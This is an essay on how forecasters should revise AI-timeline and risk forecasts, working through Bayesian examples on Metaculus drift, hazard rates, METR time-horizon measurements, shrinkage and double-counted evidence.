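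The failure of imagination that makes this procedure necessary can also make its result wrong. Suppose a "scary smart" model would take the forecaster to 50%, so she should be at 42% now, but she guesses in advance that it would take her only to 20%. Her total is then 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%, which is far too low even though the arithmetic is correct. She can guard against this by describing each result in detail before estimating how it would change her forecast, and by recalling how far comparable results moved her in the past. Keeping the sheet also helps, because she can compare her estimates with her later forecasts. If the AI systems match the human teams and she finds herself at 90% when she had written 70%, she either learned something that was not on her list or misjudged how she would react, and she can allow for that next time.

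### Where "all the way" is

A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objected that nobody can know what "all the way" means until the revisions have stopped. This is a good objection to extrapolating from past revisions, because a forecaster who has gone from 10% to 15% to 20% cannot tell from those numbers alone whether she will end up at 25% or 95%. Another commenter pointed out that the trend may already have gone too far. For example, a forecaster might become a little more confident each time another acquaintance announces that they now expect AGI soon. If they all changed their minds because of the same piece of research, she has counted it many times and should partly reverse her revisions.

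Conditional forecasts avoid both problems because they don't use past revisions. The forecaster calculated the 41% in the table from what she expects to see and what she would conclude from it. The estimate may be wrong, but she can calculate it today, and other people can question each number she used. An upward trend in her old forecasts is a reason to do the calculation, but she can't work out the result from the trend.

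Yudkowsky's question about where Metaculus will be in three years needs the same care, because the Metaculus figure was a median date, and even a rational forecaster may expect her median to move. She should apply the procedure to the probability of arrival by each year, such as 2030 or 2035, and take as her new median the year when the averaged probability reaches 50%, rather than adopt the median she expects to have later.

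The Metaculus date also shows how risky extrapolation is. Yudkowsky replied to Jotto999 that his April remark had implicitly predicted a further move within three years, and that one came within a month. A commenter answered that most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted the same because the date was so volatile, and gave an 80% chance that the median on the general AI question would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years. The community's date later went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, so anyone who had extended the spring's trend would have been far off by autumn. The date then moved back to March 2038.

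Jotto999's main complaint was that Yudkowsky published no forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky had declined to name years, calling the practice "cognitively harmful", and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050. Without a distribution from 2016 and another from 2022, nobody can check whether he revised his forecast all the way or how close it came to where it should have been. His record is therefore weak evidence that people can follow the principle, though this doesn't count against the principle itself.

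### Drift as evidence of sluggishness

A more modest version of the view treats drift as some evidence that forecasters react sluggishly to news. Forecasters who revise correctly will sometimes drift in one direction too, but sluggish ones will do so more often. One participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's remarks guessed that the drift on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its forecasters were sluggish than if they were revising correctly, though he admitted that he had made the number up. Using his number, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the forecasters were sluggish should raise it to 67% after seeing the drift, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to 33%.

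Several drifting forecasts provide less evidence than they seem to, because questions about AI are closely related, and one impressive model can move the forecasts for all of them on the same day. Five questions that each gave odds of 2 to 1 would together give 32 to 1 only if they were unrelated.

The starting probability matters as much as the 2 to 1, and there is some evidence about it. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* used about 1,000 yes-or-no questions to test whether one day's change in the community forecast predicted the next day's. If forecasters were slow to update, a rise would tend to follow a rise. On most questions the opposite happened, probably because small crowds produce noisy forecasts that are then corrected. The questions with the most predictions did show slight momentum, with a correlation of roughly 0.1, so a one-point rise predicted a further rise of about a tenth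 of a point the next day. The effect vanished over two days. These results are evidence against the idea that Metaculus forecasters are slow to absorb ordinary news. They are much less relevant to Yudkowsky's charge, which concerns a failure to draw conclusions over several years, because a crowd could absorb each day's news and still make that mistake.

Criticising people for drift can also backfire. A forecaster who expects ridicule for going from 10% to 15% to 20% could avoid it by jumping straight to 20%, but it is easier to stay at 10% or stop publishing. Carlsmith thinks embarrassment, status and group loyalty do more to stop people changing their minds than a wish to match their old numbers. He advises against mocking those who do change.

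## The case that steady one-way revision can be rational

Gregory Lewis, replying to Yudkowsky's remarks about Metaculus, argued that a forecaster can rationally revise in the same direction year after year. He thinks that on the questions forecasters usually answer, it is normal to expect many small moves one way, balanced by a rare large move the other way. He therefore considers a run of revisions in one direction an unreliable sign of irrationality.

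### Questions with a deadline

Many questions ask whether something that could happen at any time, such as a war or the death of a head of state, will happen before a certain date. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 thinks that AI has a 10% chance of reaching some threshold in each coming year, if it has not done so already. This 10% is the hazard rate. The chance of five years without arrival is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so she gives a 41% chance of arrival by the end of 2031. If 2027 passes quietly, only four years remain, and her forecast falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The 10% chance that AI reaches the threshold in 2027, which would take her to 100%, balances this fall:

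0.9 × 34.4% + 0.1 × 100% = 41%.

| If AI has not reached the threshold by the end of | Chance of arrival by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% |
| 2027 | 34% |
| 2028 | 27% |
| 2029 | 19% |
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2031 | 0% |

The forecaster has a 59% chance of lowering her forecast five times in a row. Forecasters who went straight to zero in December 2026, as a critic who noticed this pattern might advise, would be wrong 41% of the time. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* recalled a similar steady fall in a prediction market on whether someone would assassinate Vladimir Putin by a given date.

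The essay itself describes a case in which the forecast rises steadily. Suppose that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone first finds a way to make it safe, which could happen at any time. As an invented example, let the chance of a solution be 10% a year for ten years, with catastrophe certain if none arrives. The chance of catastrophe starts at 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. It rises to 59% after five years without a solution and to 90% after nine, though a solution in any year would take it to zero. At the outset, the forecast had a 39% chance of reaching 90%, which is the most that the limit on growing credences allows (35% divided by 90%).

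### Dates that recede

A forecaster who gives a date will usually see it move later. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the average wait is ten years, so in December 2026 she expects AI to reach the threshold in 2036. If 2027 passes quietly, she again expects to wait ten years, until 2037. The chance of an early arrival balances the delay:

0.9 × 2037 + 0.1 × 2027 = 2036.

Most people who watch for a rare event therefore see their timelines lengthen until the event happens.

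The forecast date can slip by more than a year each year if the forecaster is unsure of the hazard rate, because every year without the event is also evidence that the rate is low. Tom Davidson built a model of AI timelines on this idea in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) applies the rule to the 65 years without AGI between 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and 2021, and gets a 1/67, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in the following year. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

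Davidson avoided this by letting the forecaster choose both the first-year chance, f, and a number v, which is larger the more firmly she holds that estimate. After n years without success, the chance for the next year is

v / (v/f + n).

If she starts at 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers her estimate to 1 in 200 when v is 1, but only to 1 in 110 when v is 10.

Suppose she starts in December 2026 with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 and v equal to 1. Her median date is the end of 2035. One quiet year lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 11 and moves the median to the end of 2037. After five quiet years, the median is 2045. Her date slips by two years for every year that passes, even though she follows the rules exactly. Davidson deliberately left what AI systems can already do out of his model. The model is therefore useful for showing the effect of waiting, but its central estimate of an 8% chance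 of AGI by 2036 is of little use for judging AI as it stands in late 2026.

How much a forecaster should revise her forecast when a period passes without the event depends on how likely she thought the event was in that period. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that each higher dose of an experimental drug may be unsafe. Doses of 100, 250 and 500 milligrams do no harm, so the patient stops listening and dies after taking 1,000. Alexander thinks people make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings about the next generation of AI models because earlier generations were safe.

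He works through an example in which one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step and a rival theory gives no chance. Someone who starts with even odds between them should still put 48.5% on the first theory after three safe steps, because it gave a 94% chance (0.98³) of getting that far safely. If the first theory had given a 90% chance of disaster per step, its probability would have fallen to about 0.1%. Likewise, a forecaster who said in 2024 that AGI had a 2% chance of arriving each year has lost almost no credibility by December 2026, but one who said 90% has lost nearly all of it.

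### Evidence that confirms the likelier answer

Forecasts can also drift on questions where the passage of time is not itself evidence. Lewis's example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January of that year, Metaculus forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. A forecaster who agreed with them should have expected most later news, such as polls, to favour him too. Lewis supposed that a favourable item would raise her forecast to 63% and an unfavourable one would lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, she must expect two in three items to be favourable. After each favourable item, she becomes a little more confident that Macron will win and that the next item will favour him.

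She can still expect particular kinds of evidence to count against her forecast. If she thinks Macron will win despite a weak economy, she should expect the economic news to lower it.

This kind of drift is often weak. Suppose each piece of evidence independently points to the right answer 70% of the time. If her credence in a claim is c, the chance that the next piece supports it is

0.7 × c + 0.3 × (1 − c).

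This chance is 50% at a credence of 50%, 54% at 60%, and 66% at 90%. Starting from 60%, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing five supporting pieces in a row, far below the 59% chance of five downward revisions in the deadline example. Confirmation can explain why a forecaster moved more often in one direction, but it poorly explains a long unbroken run by someone who started near 50%.

Evidence moves a careful forecaster towards the truth on average, even if most individual pieces point away from it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, proved that new evidence never lowers the average credence in whichever possibility is true. In their example, Alice is 90% confident that a die is fair and gives a 10% chance that it is loaded to show a five on one throw in five instead of one in six. If the die is loaded, 80% of throws show another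 number, and such a throw lowers her credence that it is loaded from 10% to 9.6%. A five raises it to 11.8%. Her average credence after one throw is then 10.06%, because the rises are rarer but large enough to slightly outweigh the falls.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people who think an AI catastrophe unlikely should usually expect reassuring evidence, such as a slowdown in AI progress or better methods of inspecting models, and so expect to grow less worried over time. If they keep growing more worried, they should suspect that something was wrong with their original estimate. Carlsmith doubts that he would have predicted such a fall in his own worry when he published his estimate of 5%.

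*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* applies the same reasoning to risks that are hard to study. Someone who gives a 10% chance that a newly proposed danger is a major threat to human survival should give about a 90% chance that clear evidence would make her less worried. If clear evidence arrives about one danger but not another, she will probably end up more worried about the second, even if she started at 10% for both. The essay suggests that this partly explains why people who study threats to human survival worry more about AI than about climate change. A commenter doubted the 10% starting figure. If 99 out of 100 alarming first impressions would later fall to 1%, and the other would rise to 100%, the right figure is about 2%.

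There are exceptions to the rule that sceptics should expect reassurance. Carlsmith credits one example to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is now 8%, and there is an 80% chance that you will see no sign and raise it to 10%, although you will probably survive. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely, that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that nobody can measure this risk in advance should also expect to become more worried before she becomes less worried. But she should expect only a small increase. If the boat passenger jumps to 50% after seeing no sign, he has either learned something else or misjudged the risk.

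### Learning about a slow trend

Forecasters can make the same error for decades because the trend they are trying to learn changes slowly. Economists have long known that professional forecasts of US interest rates tend to miss in the same direction repeatedly, and that when forecasters raise their predictions, they usually don't raise them enough. Many economists took this as evidence of irrationality or inattention. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) proposed instead that the forecasters were reasoning well but did not know how interest rates behave over the long run.

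The researchers modelled the interest rate as the sum of two parts, one whose changes are permanent and one whose changes fade. The two can look alike from one quarter to the next, so it takes a very long time to learn how much of the movement is permanent. They then simulated a forecaster who starts in 1951 and revises her beliefs by the rules of probability as the real data arrive. She begins by thinking large permanent changes are unlikely, which was reasonable because the United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard, with fairly stable interest rates in peacetime. Rates then climbed for decades and fell for decades, and her forecasts showed the same kinds of error as the professionals' forecasts.

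Farmer and colleagues also generated 500 artificial histories from a model whose true settings they knew. When the simulated forecaster began by underestimating how long changes in the interest rate last, her errors tended to be in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.16 between successive errors in forecasts one quarter ahead. When she began by overestimating how long the changes last, the correlation was −0.34, so her errors tended to alternate in direction. When her initial beliefs were centred on the truth, the correlation was close to zero. In the first case, she was still far from the truth after nearly 70 years of data. Only someone who already knew the true settings could have seen the pattern. She could not have used it to improve her forecasts, because at every point she expected her future errors to average zero.

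The researchers chose the starting beliefs in their main model so that it would reproduce the professionals' errors. They therefore showed that rational learning can produce such errors, but not that it caused the professionals' errors. They also note that learning is fast when a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do.

Forecasters of AI have had a similar problem with METR's time horizon. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress might have sped up permanently, but the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by a return to roughly the old rate. A time horizon of five hours would grow to about 17 hours in a year if it doubled every 210 days, and to about 33 hours if it doubled every 135 days.

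*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes how one forecaster faced this choice at the start of the year. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours to allow for a faster trend, and within about a month she thought she had been too cautious. A forecaster who gives some probability to each of two trends will revise repeatedly in one direction if the faster trend is real. Whether she should have seen it sooner depends on how clearly the early data distinguished the two.

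### When the crowd catches up

Yudkowsky presented himself as having reached a conclusion years before the crowd moved towards it. Lewis warns that such a record is weak evidence of skill, because an overconfident forecaster will often have one too. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% on each of ten questions, and nine of the ten events happen. If a forecaster says 99% every time, the crowd will move towards her forecast on nine questions.

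The Brier score shows that she is nevertheless the worse forecaster. Lewis calculates it by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), then adding the squared gap for the opposite answer. Lower scores are better.

| | Crowd at 90% | Forecaster at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each event that happens | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Score on the event that does not | 1.62 | 1.96 |
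| Average over ten questions | 0.180 | 0.196 |

On the first nine questions her score is a hundred times better than the crowd's, and she would look brilliant to anyone who judged her then. But she loses more on the one miss than she gained on the other nine. Saying 99% beats the crowd only if the events happen more than 94.5% of the time, and ten questions are too few to establish that they do.

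Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can also help distinguish rational drift from sluggishness. If a forecaster revises correctly, the events she puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether 80% was her first forecast or her tenth. If she instead starts at 60%, sees evidence that justifies 80%, and moves only to 70%, such events will happen about 80% of the time over many questions. Lewis suggests looking for forecasters whose first forecasts are well calibrated but whose later ones are increasingly underconfident. This test requires a long record on many questions, which is hard to collect for AI thresholds because few have been reached and one advance can settle several questions at once.

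### What the passage of time cannot explain

As time passes without an event, the chance that it will happen in the next year can rise even as the chance that it will ever happen falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this effect in searches. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 gives AI a 10% chance of reaching the threshold in each year from 2027 to 2034, and a 20% chance of never reaching it. If AI has not reached the threshold by the end of 2030, the chance that it will do so in the next year has risen from 10% to 17%, but the chance that it will ever do so has fallen from 80% to 67%. Her median wait has shortened from five years to three, but her median date has moved from 2031 to 2033.

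Although the wait can shorten, the date cannot move earlier merely because time has passed. Let F(x) be the probability she now gives to arrival by date x. If nothing has happened by an earlier date t, and she has learned nothing else, her new probability is

[F(x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)],

which is never higher than F(x). For example, if she gives 5% to arrival by the end of 2027 and 50% to arrival by the end of 2035, a quiet 2027 lowers the second figure to 45/95, or 47%. The same is true for every date she might choose, so her median can only stay where it is or move later.

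The passage of time can therefore explain why a forecaster keeps pushing her date back, but not why she keeps bringing it forward. The slightly shorter timelines in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, had to come from new evidence or a change in the project's model. The passage of time also cannot explain the Metaculus shift that Yudkowsky complained about, because that date had moved earlier. One reader defended him by saying that he was criticising forecasters for failing to foresee particular advances in AI, not for drift in general. Lewis's deadline argument does not answer that criticism.

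Confirmation can explain some shortening of timelines, but mainly for forecasters who already thought early arrival more likely. A forecaster who gives 60% to arrival around 2030 and 40% to arrival around 2050 should expect most evidence to favour 2030. If she instead gives 80% to 2050, she should expect most evidence to favour 2050, so a series of revisions towards 2030 means that events have repeatedly surprised her. At the outset, she should have given at most a one-in-four chance that her credence in arrival around 2030 would rise from 20% to 80%.

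A forecaster could move her date earlier several times without reasoning badly if a gradual trend kept proving faster than she expected. She should then be able to name the trend she underestimated, such as the growth of time horizons, and show that the earlier data left it in doubt. Her new forecast should also account for the faster trend, so that she no longer expects her next revision to move the date earlier on average.

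## The case for revising only part of the way

Partial revision means moving a forecast only some of the way towards what the newest evidence alone suggests. People who favour it think forecasters tend to overrate the latest news about AI. A measurement may be noisy, several reports may rest on one finding, and a fast trend may slow down. When a forecaster allows for these possibilities, a partial revision is often what probability theory requires.

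### Noisy measurements

METR publishes wide margins of error for its time horizons. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the researchers who devised the measure, puts the usual margin at about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The researcher had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

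The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and that for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. A forecaster who concluded from this that AI progress had sped up would have been reacting partly to METR's choice of tasks.

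Statisticians deal with noise by shrinkage, which means moving only part of the way from the value they expected towards the value they measured. If m is the expected value and x is the measurement, the new estimate is

m + w × (x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

Here s is the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty before the measurement, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement's error. The formula assumes that the uncertainty and the error both follow bell curves. A noisier measurement has a larger e, so w is smaller and the forecaster revises the forecast less.

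Errors in time horizons are easier to express as ratios, so the formula works best on the logarithms of the time horizons. Suppose a forecaster expected Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to have a time horizon of about 7 hours, and was 95% sure that her forecast was within a factor of two. METR estimated about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. On the logarithmic scale, s is 0.35 and e is 0.64. That makes w 23%, so her new estimate should be just under 8 hours. If METR could measure time horizons to within 20%, w would be 94% and she should move to 11.6 hours.

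There was also a specific reason to suspect that 12 hours was too high. METR has timed people on only a few of its longest tasks and has to estimate how long the rest take. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the tasks with the longest estimates are probably the most overestimated. One rough correction for this lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 to about 7.6 hours. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered it to 7.2 hours, but the analyst attributed that drop mainly to chance, since the set of tasks was small.

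Long-run trends are much more reliable than single estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human completion times could shift individual time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Over short periods, noise can hide even large improvements. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 overlap substantially, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out fifteen months later and was obviously more capable. A single new model therefore justifies only a small revision to a forecast, though several years of models can justify a large one.

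### Dramatic events

Scott Alexander argues in *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024) that people should estimate in advance how often a type of event happens, then change their minds very little when one occurs. He thinks that if officials had studied how often terrorist attacks happen before September 2001, they would have expected an enormous one about every fifty years and prepared for it. They could then have kept roughly the same policy when it came.

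His worked example concerns pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. One theory gives a 33% chance of such a pandemic per decade, and another gives 10%. Someone who thinks the theories equally likely should put the chance at 21.5%. If she learns that a leak caused COVID-19, the probability of the more alarming theory rises to 33/(33 + 10), or 77%, and her forecast for the next decade becomes

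0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 28%.

If she learns that a leak did not cause it, her forecast falls to 20%. Alexander concludes that the cause matters little for policy, because anyone who would ban dangerous research at 28% should probably ban it at 20% too.

The revision from 21.5% to 28% is as large as the evidence justifies, though it may look timid. A forecaster who moved to 33% would be treating one pandemic as proof of the more alarming theory.

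Alexander allows for larger revisions when an event exposes a flaw in the forecaster's model, or when she had thought the event almost impossible. He also accepts that dramatic events help people act together, because everyone is paying attention at once. His argument works best for events that recur at a fairly steady rate, so it is harder to apply to AI, where abilities keep growing and a forecaster may have few earlier cases to count.

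People who learn as much as they can from each event may also keep reversing themselves. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which was closely linked to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, people told the movement to challenge suspect chief executives early and to insist on strong boards. Then OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and people drew the opposite lessons.

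AI forecasters had a smaller scare in February 2026, when METR first put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood as having gone "from feverish to panicked". The following week, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. A forecaster using shrinkage would have revised their forecast only slightly each time.

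The general mood can also influence people who think they are reasoning independently. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, once attributed a change in her timelines mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events. A critic found it suspicious that her timelines had moved in the same direction as those of the people around her, since there was no clear reason why fresh thinking should follow the general mood.

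### Counting evidence twice

A forecast can drift steadily because the forecaster is overreacting, as well as because she is reacting too slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will reach some threshold by 2030. She reads an evaluation whose result is twice as likely if AI will reach the threshold as if it will not. She should double her odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. Over the next few months, four colleagues tell her that they have become more worried, and she doubles her odds each time, which takes her forecast from 33% to 50%, 67%, 80% and then 89%.

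If all four colleagues were reacting to the same evaluation, she has counted it five times and should move back to 33%, though a critic who saw only her published forecasts might say she is revising too slowly and should go to 95%. Her colleagues' opinions may still deserve some weight, because they may have checked the evaluation or know something relevant. If each opinion justified multiplying her odds by 1.2, she should be at 51%.

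Dependence between pieces of evidence is harder to notice when they come as separate numbers. METR calculates a model's 50% and 80% time horizons from one curve fitted to the same test runs, so a rise in both is not two independent findings. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have focused on partly because computers can check the answers automatically. Together, the results are therefore good evidence of faster progress in programming but much weaker evidence about biological weapons. A forecaster can look for double counting by asking how many of her reasons for revising would disappear if one evaluator withdrew one result.

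### One measurement and two trends

At the start of 2026, forecasters had to choose between two trends in time horizons. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that the faster growth would probably not last. Developers had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, but expanding it further would be harder once it used a large share of their computing power. The essay predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, though it allowed that progress might speed up instead.

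Even if growth slowed, models would keep the capabilities they had already gained. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as if they doubled every seven months. A forecaster who found the argument plausible should have fully revised her view of what AI could already do, but only partly revised her view of how fast it would improve.

Cotra was the forecaster, mentioned earlier, who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In January 2026 she started from a time horizon of five hours. The two trends gave these figures for the end of the year:

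5 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours

5 × 2^(12/4) = 40 hours.

Her median for the longest time horizon METR would report by then was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40. She got 24 by rounding up the result of a rule of thumb, but giving the two trends even odds would have led to a similar number, since the geometric mean of their projections, 16 and 40 hours, is about 25.

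Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then the seven-month trend predicted a time horizon of 6.4 hours and the four-month trend predicted 7.7. METR's estimate of 12 hours was nearer to the faster trend, but the two predictions were still so close together that a noisy measurement could hardly distinguish them. If the error is lognormal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is again 0.64. An estimate of 12 hours is then more likely under the faster trend by a factor of

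exp( ([ln(12/6.4)]² − [ln(12/7.7)]²) / (2 × 0.64²) ) ≈ 1.27.

A forecaster who began with even odds should therefore put 1.27/2.27, or 56%, on the faster trend. Her end-of-year forecast should rise by little more than an hour, from about 26 hours to 27.

This result depends on how large the error is. METR's interval extends much further above 12 hours than below. METR also notes that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than the individual estimates, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

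| Assumption | Probability of the four-month trend |
|---|---|
| Estimate of 12 hours, error from the whole interval | 56% |
| Error from the narrower, lower side of the interval | 64% |
| Error half as large as the whole interval implies | 72% |
| Estimate of 7.2 hours, from private tasks only | 50% |

### Why Cotra moved further

On 5 March Cotra wrote that she now expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave more weight to individual results than to the February estimate of 12 hours, which she did not take literally and which could not justify the new forecast on its own. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. In six attempts at each, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. Elsewhere, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks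 or months.

Cotra had also thought of a way for time horizons to grow faster than either trend. People usually divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces, but a one-hour task is much harder to divide. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage far larger projects by giving the pieces to copies of itself. Cotra doubted this would work completely, but the possibility made time horizons at the end of the year much harder to predict.

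Part of her revision corrected a mistake. She realised that the trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours if she had calculated it exactly, and that the pace of 2025 alone would have given 54. She had taken the faster trend seriously in January, so her median should have been higher even before Opus 4.6 appeared.

The two forecasts also concern different quantities. In January she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report, and in March she predicted the horizon it would measure if its tasks were long enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Someone could, without contradiction, have expected METR to report 24 hours and the true figure to be 100 hours.

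Cotra's new evidence was weaker than it first appears. The 14 solved tasks came from the same test runs as the 12-hour estimate, so she could not count both in full. With six attempts at a task, it is also fairly easy to succeed once. The reported results are consistent with an overall success rate of anywhere from 30% to 65% on the 19 tasks. The browser and the compiler were independent evidence, but their specifications were unusually precise, and she thinks AI agents do much better on such tasks.

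If time horizons keep doubling every 3.5 months, as they did in 2025, starting from the 12-hour estimate gives a forecast of roughly 100 hours. Starting from the 7.2 hours that METR found on its private tasks gives about 61. Cotra had good reason to forecast well over 27 hours, but how much higher she went depended mostly on judgement.

She did not make a similar change to her forecast for the automation of AI research. In January she gave a 10% chance that, by the end of 2026, the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. Other forecasters told her this seemed high. In March she still thought 10% was about right, because AI systems still seemed worse than people at research judgement and creativity.

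### Compromises that no hypothesis supports

Neither trend predicted 24 hours, but 24 was a reasonable median because it left about half the probability on each side. The forecast would have been poor if Cotra had been confident that the figure would be close to 24. A forecaster who believes in the two trends should expect something near 16 hours or near 40, and if later data rule out the slower trend, she should raise her forecast to 40. Someone who always averages her old forecast with the new evidence would stop at about 32, even though she has no theory that makes 32 likely.

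METR's correction is an even clearer case for revising fully. Once METR found the mistake in its calculation, its original estimate of 14.5 hours was no longer evidence. A forecaster who settled on 13 hours to be cautious would have been giving weight to an error. To justify staying near an old forecast, she needs to say what would have to be true for it to be right, and how probable that still is.

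### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and he thinks anyone with a narrow forecast underestimates the chance that those who disagree are closer to the truth. Many experts are themselves very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a median of 2030 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI when Ord wrote in 2026, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

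Ord wants governments to prepare for early arrival despite the uncertainty. He compares a minister who picks whichever plausible date suits her to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. He also wants people who work on AI risk to start some projects that take five years or more to produce results.

Ord's argument is about how wide a forecast should be, not how far to revise it. In the shrinkage formula, greater initial uncertainty makes w larger, so a precise measurement should move an unsure forecaster further than a confident one. A broad forecast therefore justifies small revisions only if the evidence about dates is weak, which Ord believes it is.

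Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' forecasts is reasonable to adopt. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to three experts, who put the chance that AI will reach a threshold by 2030 at 60%, 30% and 10%. Her own forecast is then 33%. A result appears that is twice as likely if the first expert is right as if either of the others is. She changes the weights to 50%, 25% and 25%, which raises her forecast to 40%. Raising it to 60% would mean dismissing the other two experts because of one moderately surprising result.

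### When the faster trend is real

If time horizons really double every four months, a forecaster who gives the two trends even odds every January will predict roughly fivefold growth each year, when actual growth is eightfold. This is a serious objection because progress was still rapid late in 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

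One reply is that she could not have known in advance which trend would continue. If she forecasts the midpoint, she is off by a factor of about 1.6 whichever trend continues. If she forecasts the faster trend, she has an even chance of being exactly right or off by a factor of 2.4. Statisticians often score forecasts by squaring the errors, and on a logarithmic scale the midpoint's average squared error is half that of the faster forecast. This defence works only while she has good reason to consider the two trends equally likely.

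A better reply is that a forecaster who revises correctly moves away from the midpoint as evidence comes in. After a year the two trends predict 16 and 40 hours, which are much easier to tell apart than 6.4 and 7.7. If METR then measures 40 hours, with an error as large as February's, she should raise her probability for the faster trend from 50% to 72%. With METR's more usual margin of a factor of two, she should raise it to 96%, and her next forecast should be nearly eightfold growth rather than fivefold again.

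A forecaster should also change her starting odds if she repeatedly errs in the same direction on different questions. If she regularly gives a fast and a slow trend even odds, and the fast one usually proves more accurate on questions that are not closely related, she should favour the fast trend on the next question before she has any measurements.

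## What studies of forecasters show about moving too little or too much

People who favour full revision suspect that forecasters move too little, while those who favour partial revision suspect they move too much. Economists and psychologists have tested both ideas on forecasts of inflation, wars, baseball games and draws from a pack of cards. They found that group averages tend to lag behind the evidence, while individuals often revise too much. The same person can also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

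### Whether one revision predicts the next

If a forecaster uses everything she knows, nobody should be able to predict her next revision from her last one. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast weakly efficient if its revisions and errors are uncorrelated with its earlier revisions. In 50 of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, the correlation between revisions was positive, so each revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction.

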